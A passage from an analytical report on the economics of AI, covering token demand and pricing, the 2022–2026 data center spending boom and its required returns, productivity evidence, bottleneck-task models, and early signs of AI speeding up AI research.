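Individual customers use AI more as time passes. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50 percent more messages and had tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The task figure counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can never fall. The message figure is more informative, but it can cover only people who joined during about six weeks in late 2025, and ChatGPT gained new features while they were using it.

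People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier did more valuable work with it than newer users. They also used it more for work and had more successful conversations, even on the same kinds of task. They may have learned to use it better, or people who got little out of it may have stopped using it.

People also seem to match the cost of AI to the value of the work. Anthropic found that conversations about work from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about work from the worst-paid third. For every extra $10 in a task's hourly wage, the share of users choosing Anthropic's most capable class of models rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points in the API, where customers pay for each token. API customers are apparently more selective, and they still pay for the best models when the work is valuable.

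Wiesner and colleagues see no natural saturation point for reasoning models. By contrast, they say, earlier waves such as search and video streaming slowed when they reached the limits of market size or human attention. They note that data centers used only about 6 percent more electricity in 2018 than in 2010.

By their own figures, computation in data centers grew by 550 percent over those eight years, or about 26 percent a year. Demand for computing had hardly saturated, and electricity use stayed flat mainly because machines became more efficient.

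The budget caps of 2026 also count against the claim about AI, because many companies could have bought longer reasoning and more agents but chose not to. Human attention is still a constraint too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

The evidence suggests that demand for AI is leveling off for some uses but not overall. Simple text tasks need little more capability than cheap models already have. The use of AI for programming and other delegated work was still growing very quickly in mid-2026, although some of that growth was wasteful use that companies have since tried to cut.

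### Why early elasticities may mislead

An elasticity measured now may be a poor guide to demand in 2030, partly because the products that would use cheap AI are still missing. According to the later version of Demirer's study, quoted in *KI ist anders*, the applications that turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy" outside a few industries. Once they are available, buyers may want more AI at every price. Economists who ignored that shift would attribute too much of the growth in AI use to falling prices, and they would miss the shift if they looked only at daily price changes.

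Tokens are also a poor unit of quantity. Suppose the price of a token halves while a company replaces its chatbot with an agent that uses ten times as many tokens per task. If the number of tasks stays the same, the company's token use rises tenfold and its bill fivefold. The calculated elasticity (log growth in tokens divided by log fall in price) is 3.3, even though the company does no more tasks than before. The agent may do them better, but the token count doesn't measure that.

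Current prices may not last. Landymore argues that AI companies are in effect subsidizing tokens to attract customers. The Toulouse School of Economics likewise interprets the simple per-token prices that developers pay as a sign that providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. People on flat monthly plans pay nothing extra for each request until they reach their limit. In 2026, Anthropic began charging business customers for usage on top of a per-person fee, and in June Microsoft announced similar pricing for a new agent. Some of the sudden effort to economize that year may therefore be a response to being charged for usage for the first time.

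Ending the subsidies might raise AI prices only briefly. A provider that sells tokens for half of what they cost to produce would have to double its price to cover the full cost. But if the cost of a given capability keeps falling by 90 percent every 16 months, the price of that capability would return to its earlier level in about five months. Customers who always want the newest model would benefit much less from falling costs.

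## The AI data center boom and its economic returns

Investors pay for both AI companies' subsidies and the data centers that run the models. Most of those data centers are owned by or built for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) collected these companies' capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The figures are in billions of dollars.

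| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

The companies' total spending for 2026 equals about 2.4 percent of US GDP, up from 0.6 percent in 2022. This share is approximate because the total includes construction abroad and other projects, such as Amazon's warehouses. Using national data, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put US spending on data centers and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, of which only about 1.3 percentage points are above the pre-boom trend.

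### Comparisons with railroads and telecom

The most widely quoted comparison with earlier booms comes from *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) by Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School. He changed his estimates between the March and September drafts. The table gives average yearly investment as a share of GDP.

| | March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–32 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.6% |
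| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–90) | 2.2% (1870–90) |
| Telecom and fiber, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Both drafts assume that a gigawatt of AI data centers costs about $41 billion. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied this by 200 gigawatts of new capacity to get $8.2 trillion. In September, he expected companies to finish only 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost about $7.5 trillion. But he also counted their spending by then on projects that would open later, which raised the total to $10.3 trillion. The higher share therefore doesn't mean he expected more working data centers by 2032.

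These are projections, and the comparison with history is rough. Van Nieuwerburgh told an interviewer that he assembled the historical figures on different bases and that the railroad figure may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock (EconoTimes, *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, 2026). The comparison with telecom is safer. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the telecom boom at about 1.5 percent of GDP, well below the AI spending forecast for 2026.

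### What the data centers must earn

Suppose the $755 billion of assets bought in 2026 last five years and lose value evenly, and investors want 10 percent a year on the money still tied up in them. In the first year, the assets must earn

755 ÷ 5 + 0.10 × 755 = 151 + 75.5 ≈ $227 billion

before the companies pay for electricity, staff or taxes. This is the user cost of capital again. It comes to 30 percent of the purchase price, less than half of what Oliner and Sichel calculated for personal computers in 1997.

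The example is simplified. The yearly requirement falls as the assets lose value, to $166 billion in the fifth year. If the companies earned the same amount every year, they would need about $199 billion a year. Buildings and power equipment, which make up about a third of the cost of an AI data center, last much longer than chips. If that third lasted 20 years, the first-year requirement would be $189 billion.

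Other simplifications make the requirement look too small. The example covers only one year's purchases. If the companies spent $755 billion every year, they would eventually own five years' worth of equipment and need about $980 billion a year. A delay in earnings would also raise the annual requirement. If the assets bought in 2026 earned nothing for two years, they would have to earn $367 billion in each of the remaining three years, instead of $199 billion in each of five.

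In November, Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $81 billion, meaning it would take in that much over a year at its current pace (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of the month (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). The two companies' combined total is about $131 billion, or about 58 percent of the $227 billion in the example.

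The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The $131 billion leaves out AI services that Google, Microsoft and others sell, and whatever Meta gains by using AI in its advertising business. But OpenAI and Anthropic need much of their revenue for staff and other costs, so only part of it reaches the owners of data centers. Including Amazon's income from renting computers to Anthropic would count some of the same dollars twice.

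#### Larger estimates of the revenue needed

Robert Bittencourt of the investment firm Apollo estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $7 billion a year to own and run (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*). Van Nieuwerburgh's construction costs give a similar figure. If computing equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 20, a gigawatt loses about $6.3 billion of value a year, and electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would add about $0.5 billion.

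Bittencourt thinks customers must pay $20 billion a year for each gigawatt, because the cloud company, the model developer and the firm that sells the application each need a margin. If all three used the same markup, it would be about 42 percent. With about 100 gigawatts running by the end of 2028, AI would need $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in annual revenue.

Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, puts the requirement at nearly $780 billion in 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh puts it at $3.7 trillion in 2032, which would require revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow by about 80 percent a year (Schneider, 2026, *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*).

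These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Bittencourt says AI revenue must grow by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6 a year for two years to reach his target, which implies current revenue of around $290 billion, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic take in. The bank UBS expects AI revenue to exceed $3.1 trillion by 2030 after six years of 30 percent annual growth. That implies a starting point of about $640 billion, so UBS must be counting far more than sales of AI models. Comparing its forecast with Zandi's requirement would make the boom look very profitable without good reason.

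Peck (2026) reports in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* that the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what six large companies had spent since 2024 and their AI revenue. This gap is not yet a loss, since most of the equipment is still new. As Peck reports it, AI revenue must grow three- or fourfold next year and again every year for a decade. Tripling every year for ten years would multiply revenue by about 59,000, so Bernstein and Cummings presumably mean that revenue must reach three or four times its current level and stay there.

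### What the spending shows about companies' beliefs

Wachter and Wachter start from the spending and ask how productive AI would have to become to justify it. In their model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar earns just enough to cover its cost:

*α* × (productivity ÷ capital)^(1 − *α*) = required return + depreciation

Here *α* is capital's share of income, about a third. The left side falls as the company adds capital, which is diminishing returns. If productivity doubles, the company can double its capital before the return on the last dollar falls back to where it was. So if companies want *m* times as much AI equipment as before, they must expect AI to be *m* times as productive.

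The rest is arithmetic, which Wachter and Wachter set out in slides about the paper. They assume that equipment loses 25 percent of its value a year. Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year, enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion (155 ÷ 0.25). In the simplest version of the model, companies build up to the new level in one year and then replace a quarter of the stock in each of the next three. Spending over the four years is then

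620 × (0.25 + *m* − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × *m*)

Wachter and Wachter put spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which makes *m* about 2.7.

This calculation doesn't include revenue or profit, so its result doesn't depend on whether the data centers are used. It measures what companies expect, or "what managers believe", as the slides put it. The same method would have shown great confidence among telecom companies in the late 1990s, but almost all of their fiber was idle a few years later.

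Three quarters of the $2,452 billion is also projected spending. It consists of the forecast for 2026 and Wachter and Wachter's own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no company had given formal guidance. If spending in 2027 equaled the 2026 forecast, *m* would be about 2.4.

According to the slides, managers may be too optimistic, in which case 2.7 is an upper bound on the true gain. Each company may have good reason to build if it expects its rivals to, but together they can still build too much. Some of the spending may also be meant to take customers from competitors, as Gordon suspected of firms' spending on computers.

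Wachter and Wachter calculate that, if the companies are right, the 2.7-fold increase would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, and that two further increases of the same size would bring the total to 58 points. Even the lower figure is far above the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast of roughly 0.7 points of total factor productivity over ten years. But it depends on managers' beliefs, which may be wrong.

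### Effects on GDP and productivity so far

Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it, because GDP includes construction. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy with and without the boom, and estimated that by the third quarter of 2026 the construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

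The effect is small mainly because Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, and these cancel out because imports are subtracted when calculating GDP. Rising share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend. With this household spending included, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent.

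Furman estimates that if data center spending fell back and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, "nothing resembling a recession". This makes it unlikely that without data centers "we'd basically be in a recession right now", as Columbia Business School quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as saying. Furman's is only one model, but anyone making a claim about recession has to account for imports and for what else people would have built. Spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent over the past year after adjusting for costs, and high interest rates may be part of the reason.

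We can't tell from any of this whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman sees signs that it does but calls them "debatable and not large", and he left them out of his simulation. Official productivity growth has recently picked up to about 2.2 percent a year, and Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the pickup lasts.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve attribute the pickup mostly to factors that came before generative AI spread. They found that AI has had only a small effect on productivity across the economy so far. Most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, so a large effect would be surprising.

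Part of the improvement may not reflect technology at all. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from measured growth of roughly 2.5 percent and argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for hours or for how intensively firms use their resources. Gordon made a similar adjustment in 2000 and was too pessimistic, so this kind of evidence deserves some caution, although growth in the late 1990s was also considerably faster than it is now.

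Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the opposite view, that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the productivity J-curve, when earlier spending on reorganization starts to raise productivity. This seems early, because if most firms hardly use AI, they can't have finished reorganizing around it. Under the J-curve, we would more naturally expect current measured productivity to understate what they are building.

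### Why investors may be disappointed

The technology companies used to pay for data centers with cash from their other businesses. In the third quarter of 2025, for the first time, the largest of them invested more than they earned from operations, according to *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the same for 2026 as a whole.

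The rest has to come from outside investors and lenders. Meta, for example, sold 80 percent of its roughly $30 billion Hyperion data center project. Lenders often provide 70 to 80 percent of the money for such buildings and their power supply. If a building costs $100 and the owners borrow $75, a 25 percent fall in its value wipes out the $25 they put in. Some companies are also starting to borrow against the chips, as airlines do with aircraft, but a chip can become obsolete much sooner than a plane.

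In January, the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate but warned that the boom depended on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations. By October lenders were more worried. In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, Krugman (2026) noted that the price of default insurance had soared for several AI companies, above all CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. He predicted that nervous lenders and local opposition to data centers would force companies to postpone or cancel many projects.

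Krugman also expects cheaper Chinese models, which are less powerful but good enough for many businesses, to hold down profits. OpenRouter's customers did choose cheap models for jobs like translation, as he would predict, but they still bought mostly from the more expensive closed models. Cheap competitors may therefore take the routine work, and the leading companies would then do well only if enough customers need the best model.

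Zandi's less dramatic forecast is that AI revenue will reach $660 billion in 2030, about 15 percent short of what he thinks is needed. The return on the capital invested would be around 4 percent, roughly what investors could get from long-term US government bonds without the risk. The revenue shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast of AI revenue four years ahead, so his forecast is a better reason to be unsure about the returns than to be confident they will be poor.

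#### The fall in AI shares

Investors were already having doubts, and shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. At the end of November, Zandi thought a meaningful correction was still possible, according to Pringle. He put the after-tax revenue shortfall at about 18 percent of the equity capital invested in AI, and said the effect on share prices would depend on how much of the shortfall was already priced in.

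The fall followed a rise in which, by Furman's figures, the value of seven leading AI companies more than tripled after ChatGPT's release, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Lower share prices mean that investors expect less profit or want a higher return for taking the risk. They are poor evidence about whether AI is useful. Amazon's shares had lost most of their value by 2001, but its online store still proved useful.

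The fall could still affect the boom itself. A company that pays for data centers by selling shares must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and lenders may see falling share prices as a warning. Households that feel poorer also spend less, which could reverse about half of the effect on GDP that Furman estimates for the boom.

### Why companies keep spending

AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in that quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Bittencourt thinks AI companies could reach even his very high target at recent growth rates, though he accepts that growth gets harder as revenue gets larger.

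There are already signs of this. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a slowdown, and Anthropic's own filing warns that growth may slow further. OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow in October or November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its internal projections. Its adjusted losses have also widened, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Two flat months are too few to establish that demand has peaked, especially as ChatGPT was gaining users at the time, but many more would be a serious problem for a company that needs its revenue to multiply.

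A better argument for more building is that capacity seems scarce. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term compute. A company would be unlikely to spend that much on short-term capacity if it had plenty under long-term contract. Telecom companies in 2002, by contrast, had too much capacity.

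Scarcity today doesn't guarantee that the data centers due to open in 2028 will be full. Builders have signed contracts, but a contract protects the owner of a data center only if the customer can pay. Anthropic alone has committed to $895 billion of compute, about 11 times its annualized revenue, and can pay for all of it only if its revenue keeps growing quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh lists dependence on a few such customers among the main risks.

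Some of the planned excess may never be built. In his September scenario, developers abandon 227 gigawatts of projects, more than they finish by 2032. Shortages of power and permits limit construction, which makes a glut like the one in fiber less likely.

### Private profit and social benefit

Investors can lose money on AI while society gains from it. Suppose a firm pays $50 for AI that does $200 worth of work, and the provider spends $60 supplying it. The provider loses $10 and the firm gains $150, so together they are $140 better off. But if the provider builds a data center and nobody uses it, the investors' loss is society's loss too, because the chips, electrical equipment and labor could have gone to something else.

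Zandi gives three reasons for expecting low returns, and each affects people other than investors differently. The first is that competition will keep prices down, which moves money from investors to customers and wastes nothing. The second is that AI chips quickly become obsolete, which is a real cost whoever bears it. The third is that businesses need time to fit AI into their work. This delay would matter less if the equipment lasted for decades, but a chip with a five-year life loses more than half of it if it sits unused for three years.

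The internet is the usual example of a technology that enriched its users more reliably than its investors. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, criticizes Krugman for predicting in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine, and cites studies that found that households gained a lot from online shopping and good internet access. Krugman now agrees that the technology boom of the 1990s changed the world, so he and Smith are closer on this point than they sound. Krugman's prediction about AI investment is mostly about who will pay for it. Cummings likewise told Peck that he expects trillions of dollars of AI profits eventually, but not as soon as current spending requires, and he isn't sure which companies will earn them.

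Social benefit can also be smaller than private profit. A data center's neighbors may face pollution from its generators and pressure on the local supply of water and electricity. These costs don't appear in the owner's accounts unless a government or a lawsuit makes the owner pay for them. Krugman also notes that a data center provides almost no local jobs once it is running.

Even a modest effect on productivity would be worth a lot to the economy as a whole. Syverson calculates that if growth stayed at 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher after a decade. If AI were responsible for a third of that increase, it would add around $740 billion a year at the economy's present size, nearly as much as the five companies plan to spend in 2026. Most of that gain could still go to workers and customers, since the owners of the data centers would receive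 only what they could charge.

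## What the waves share and whether AI differs

Each wave of computing paid off first in a few obvious uses, and growth revived when people found different ones. The table compares the earlier waves with AI.

| Wave | First uses | First sign of diminishing returns | What renewed growth | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes, 1951 to late 1970s | Payroll, billing | By 1968, large companies expected only minor savings from more clerical work | Reservation systems, databases, minicomputers | Weak choice of projects, slow changes in how people worked |
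| Personal computers, 1980–95 | Word processing, spreadsheets | After 1987, spending hardly rose as a share of the economy | The web, faster price cuts | Users' time |
| Internet, 1995–2004 | Finding information, online shopping | From 2000 to 2002, buyers hardly responded to lower prices | New kinds of stores and warehouses | The time it took to reorganize |
| Smartphones and cloud services, after 2004 | Mobile internet, rented computing | Productivity growth more than halved while chips kept improving | Software, from about 2017 | Disputed, possibly a shortage of new uses |
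| AI, since 2022 | Writing, information, programming | Buyers choose cheap, weak models for translation | Agents | People's time for checking, possibly money |

These revivals came mostly from new uses rather than from more computing for the old ones. Airlines' reservation systems and banks' cash machines, for example, did something new with records that earlier programs had created. Chips kept improving throughout, so the limits mostly involved people. AI could therefore break the pattern if it needs much less human time, or if it can find new uses for itself.

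### Machines that work without a person

In his argument about fixed human time, Gordon assumed that someone had to sit at each machine. He wrote in 2000 that "trucks will always need at least one driver" and that commercial aircraft would always need two pilots. He also listed many jobs that depend on hands and eyes or on meeting people, such as auto mechanic, hotel housekeeper, dentist and barber.

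He was wrong about trucks. The American self-driving truck company Aurora started driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025 and later added night driving and a route to El Paso, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*. An observer still rode along at the request of one of Aurora's partners. In early 2026, Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* said a new fleet would soon make the observer unnecessary.

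*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. But the business is still tiny. Aurora was operating only ten trucks in December 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 it lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (CFi.CN, 2026).

Aurora's plans are much bigger. It wants 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026, earning about $80 million a year at a little over $2 a mile. Each truck would have to cover nearly 200,000 miles a year, or almost 550 miles every day. One driver could not keep that up, so a driverless truck can cover more miles as well as save a wage. The trucking company Hirschbach plans to add 500 of the trucks in 2027 and 2028. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's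 manufacturing partner aims to build 1,000 a year.

Other companies are not as far along. In September, Aurora's competitor Kodiak was still preparing to launch driverless long-haul service by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test self-driving trucks only in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the state's rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

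Driverless trucks refute Gordon's "always", but they show how slowly machines can take over a physical job. Paxton notes that highway driving looked easy to automate because it mostly means following a known route, yet the industry took about ten years after the self-driving boom of the mid-2010s to show "signs of life".

AI agents have spread much faster in office work, where they need no new vehicles or permits. They ease Gordon's limit, because a person can hand over hours of work in a few minutes, but someone still has to decide what the agent should do and check whether it did the work properly.

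### Human review as the next limit

Suppose checking a piece of work takes a quarter as long as doing it. Even if AI did the work instantly, a person who checked all of it could finish at most four times as much as before:

maximum output = time to do the work ÷ time to check it

One software company ran into this limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose several hundred engineers had unlimited AI budgets. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally check before adding it to the main code.

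The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The changes were also larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this measure, AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, perhaps partly because of better models or automated reviews, so AI's total effect could be between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold.

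The effect was also uneven. The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers used AI more. Developers' output rose by 44 percent in newer collections of code and by about 12 percent in those from before 2022, though the 12 percent rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

Human reviewers could not keep up with the increase in pull requests. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

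So the company got around the limit partly by having people check less. He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality, and developers did not, for example, reverse a larger share of changes. But such measures can miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain in three years. Human review is therefore partly a limit that companies choose, and how far they can safely relax it depends on how reliable AI is.

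The company's AI spending also shows diminishing returns. From July 2025 to April 2026, spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while each developer's output grew by roughly 18 pull requests a month, to about 1.7 times its earlier level. If AI caused all of that increase, each additional pull request cost about $45 in AI use. At the start, the company spent less than $2 on AI per pull request.

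Even $45 may be a bargain if a change would otherwise take an engineer several hours. The comparison leaves out reviewers' time and another AI tool the company was phasing out. But it shows that a company can get much less for each extra dollar and still have good reason to spend it.

He and his colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the company was unusually keen on AI. They also see a parallel with earlier computers, which brought returns only after firms had reorganized. The company reorganized its reviews within months, whereas retailers had taken much longer to build new stores and warehouses.

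### How much of the economy AI affects

Making programmers faster adds little to the whole economy if most other work stays the same. In his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity with a short formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy's work affected × average cost saving

He started from ratings of which tasks language models could help with. Those tasks made up about 20 percent of the economy's work. He then assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of them within ten years, or about 4.6 percent of all work.

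He estimated the cost saving by averaging two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, and got a 27 percent saving on labor. Labor is a little more than half the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years.

The arithmetic is sound for small changes, so the dispute is about the inputs. The table shows the effect of using higher values for them. The first row is Acemoglu's estimate, and the other rows use invented numbers. Labor is 55 percent of costs in every row.

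| Share of work AI can help with | Part of it that companies use AI for | Saving on labor | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 23% | 50% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 5.5% |

Later evidence has changed the first column most. The ratings were made when language models mainly answered questions and drafted text. Agents can now carry out many software tasks that take a person a day or more, and non-developers have also started to delegate work to them. The share of work that AI could help with is therefore probably well above 20 percent, although nobody has measured it reliably for the agents of late 2026.

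The 23 percent figure is also out of date. It came from research on computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a system designed for one task. A general model can do many tasks without a separate system for each. But a firm with access to a model may not profit from using it, and most firms still use AI very little.

Acemoglu's estimate of a 27 percent saving on labor has held up better. He and colleagues report, more exactly, that a developer's output rises to 1.46 times its earlier level, which means about 32 percent less time on each change. They also cite a separate study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, which found about 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks when engineers used AI most, a saving of about 29 percent. Both savings are close to Acemoglu's estimate. But in another study they cite, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI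 tools.

These results are for software, where AI's output is comparatively easy to check, so applying them to the rest of the economy would be risky. They also measure changes to code, and the value to customers may have risen by less.

Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low, mainly because AI can do more kinds of work than he assumed. But even the last row of the table amounts to only about half a percentage point of extra growth a year, roughly half of the acceleration after 1995. AI would have to take over most work or speed up invention to have a much larger effect. Acemoglu left out AI's effect on science because he didn't expect AI to produce large scientific advances within ten years.

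### Bottleneck tasks

Cheap AI may also matter less as it takes over more work, because people still have to do the rest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this argument in their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, production takes many tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

Suppose an insurer's staff spend 20 percent of their time on paperwork and 80 percent inspecting damaged houses, and every claim needs both. If AI does all the paperwork, the staff can spend all their time on inspections and handle 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many claims, however good the AI becomes at paperwork. This assumes that people who did paperwork can learn to inspect houses. If they can't, the insurer saves on wages but handles no more claims.

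In general, if the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and workers can move between them,

maximum output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work that becomes free)

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when inputs must be used in fixed proportions. If it is 0.5, firms can do somewhat more of the cheap tasks to make up for doing less of the expensive ones, and the maximum is the square of the number in the formula.

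| Share of work that becomes free | Maximum output, fixed proportions | Maximum output, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one or more, there is no maximum. Small differences in how easily tasks replace one another therefore matter a great deal once AI can do most work.

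This model helps explain why falling hardware prices alone could not have transformed the economy. In the late 1990s, hardware accounted for about 1.3 percent of private business output. If proportions were fixed and everything else had stayed the same, free hardware would have raised output by at most about that much. The larger gains had to come from new uses and from reorganizing work around computers.

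In this model, making one task cheaper brings diminishing returns, but automating more tasks brings increasing returns. With fixed proportions, going from no automation to 5 percent of tasks raises output by about 5 percent, while going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it. AI could therefore seem disappointing for years and then have a very large effect as it automates the last few bottlenecks. Even the lower figure for 95 percent, a 20-fold increase in output, equals about 150 years of economic growth at 2 percent a year.

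Bottlenecks could also delay this for a long time. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti included them in a model based on the history of automation. In their model, growth sped up, but output was only about 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been otherwise, and 19 percent higher in 2060. This is evidence that bottlenecks can slow even a very powerful technology. But the model could be much too pessimistic if AI takes over tasks faster than earlier machines did.

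Bottlenecks can change. Human review was a bottleneck at the software company, which moved most of it to AI within a year. Factory owners gave each machine its own electric motor, which freed them from the layout that steam engines required. A firm that redesigns its work may no longer need the slow task, so the elasticity of substitution is likely to be higher over ten years than over one.

Many of the jobs on Gordon's list would be harder to redesign. An AI agent can write a repair manual, but someone still has to fix the car. Some people will also pay for human contact, such as with a nurse or a bartender, even if a machine could do the job. Such work could take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

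#### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus looked for evidence on whether information could replace other inputs. The singularity in the title is a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate without obvious limit.

His argument depends on how spending changes as computing gets cheaper. If information easily replaces labor and ordinary equipment (an elasticity of substitution above one), firms buy so much more of it that its share of spending rises. If the elasticity is below one, information's share falls, and growth depends increasingly on the inputs that improve more slowly.

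Nordhaus tested for other consequences of an approaching singularity, including faster productivity growth and capital taking a larger share of income. He did not find most of them in the data. The main exceptions were that capital's share had risen and that information technology made up a growing part of capital. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

More recent data give the other side a little more support. Software capital's share of American business income has grown, and companies have sharply increased their spending on AI data centers. But a rising share can also mean that people have found new uses for computing, or that investors are overbuilding. Productivity growth is also still below its late-1990s rate, and even further below what one would expect near a singularity.

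Nordhaus's tests also rely on past data. A technology that had just begun to replace researchers might barely show up in national data until its effects were very large. AI companies are a better place to look for early evidence of that change.

### AI that improves itself

People had to find the new uses that revived earlier waves of computing. Businesses had owned mainframes for more than two decades before spreadsheets became popular. If AI could invent its own uses or design better AI, people might no longer run out of valuable uses before new ones appear.

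The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains how AI could improve itself by doing research that produces more capable AI, which could then do more research. This is called recursive self-improvement if it needs no human intervention. In late 2026 AI wrote code, ran experiments and sometimes tested its own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

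#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of such a loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

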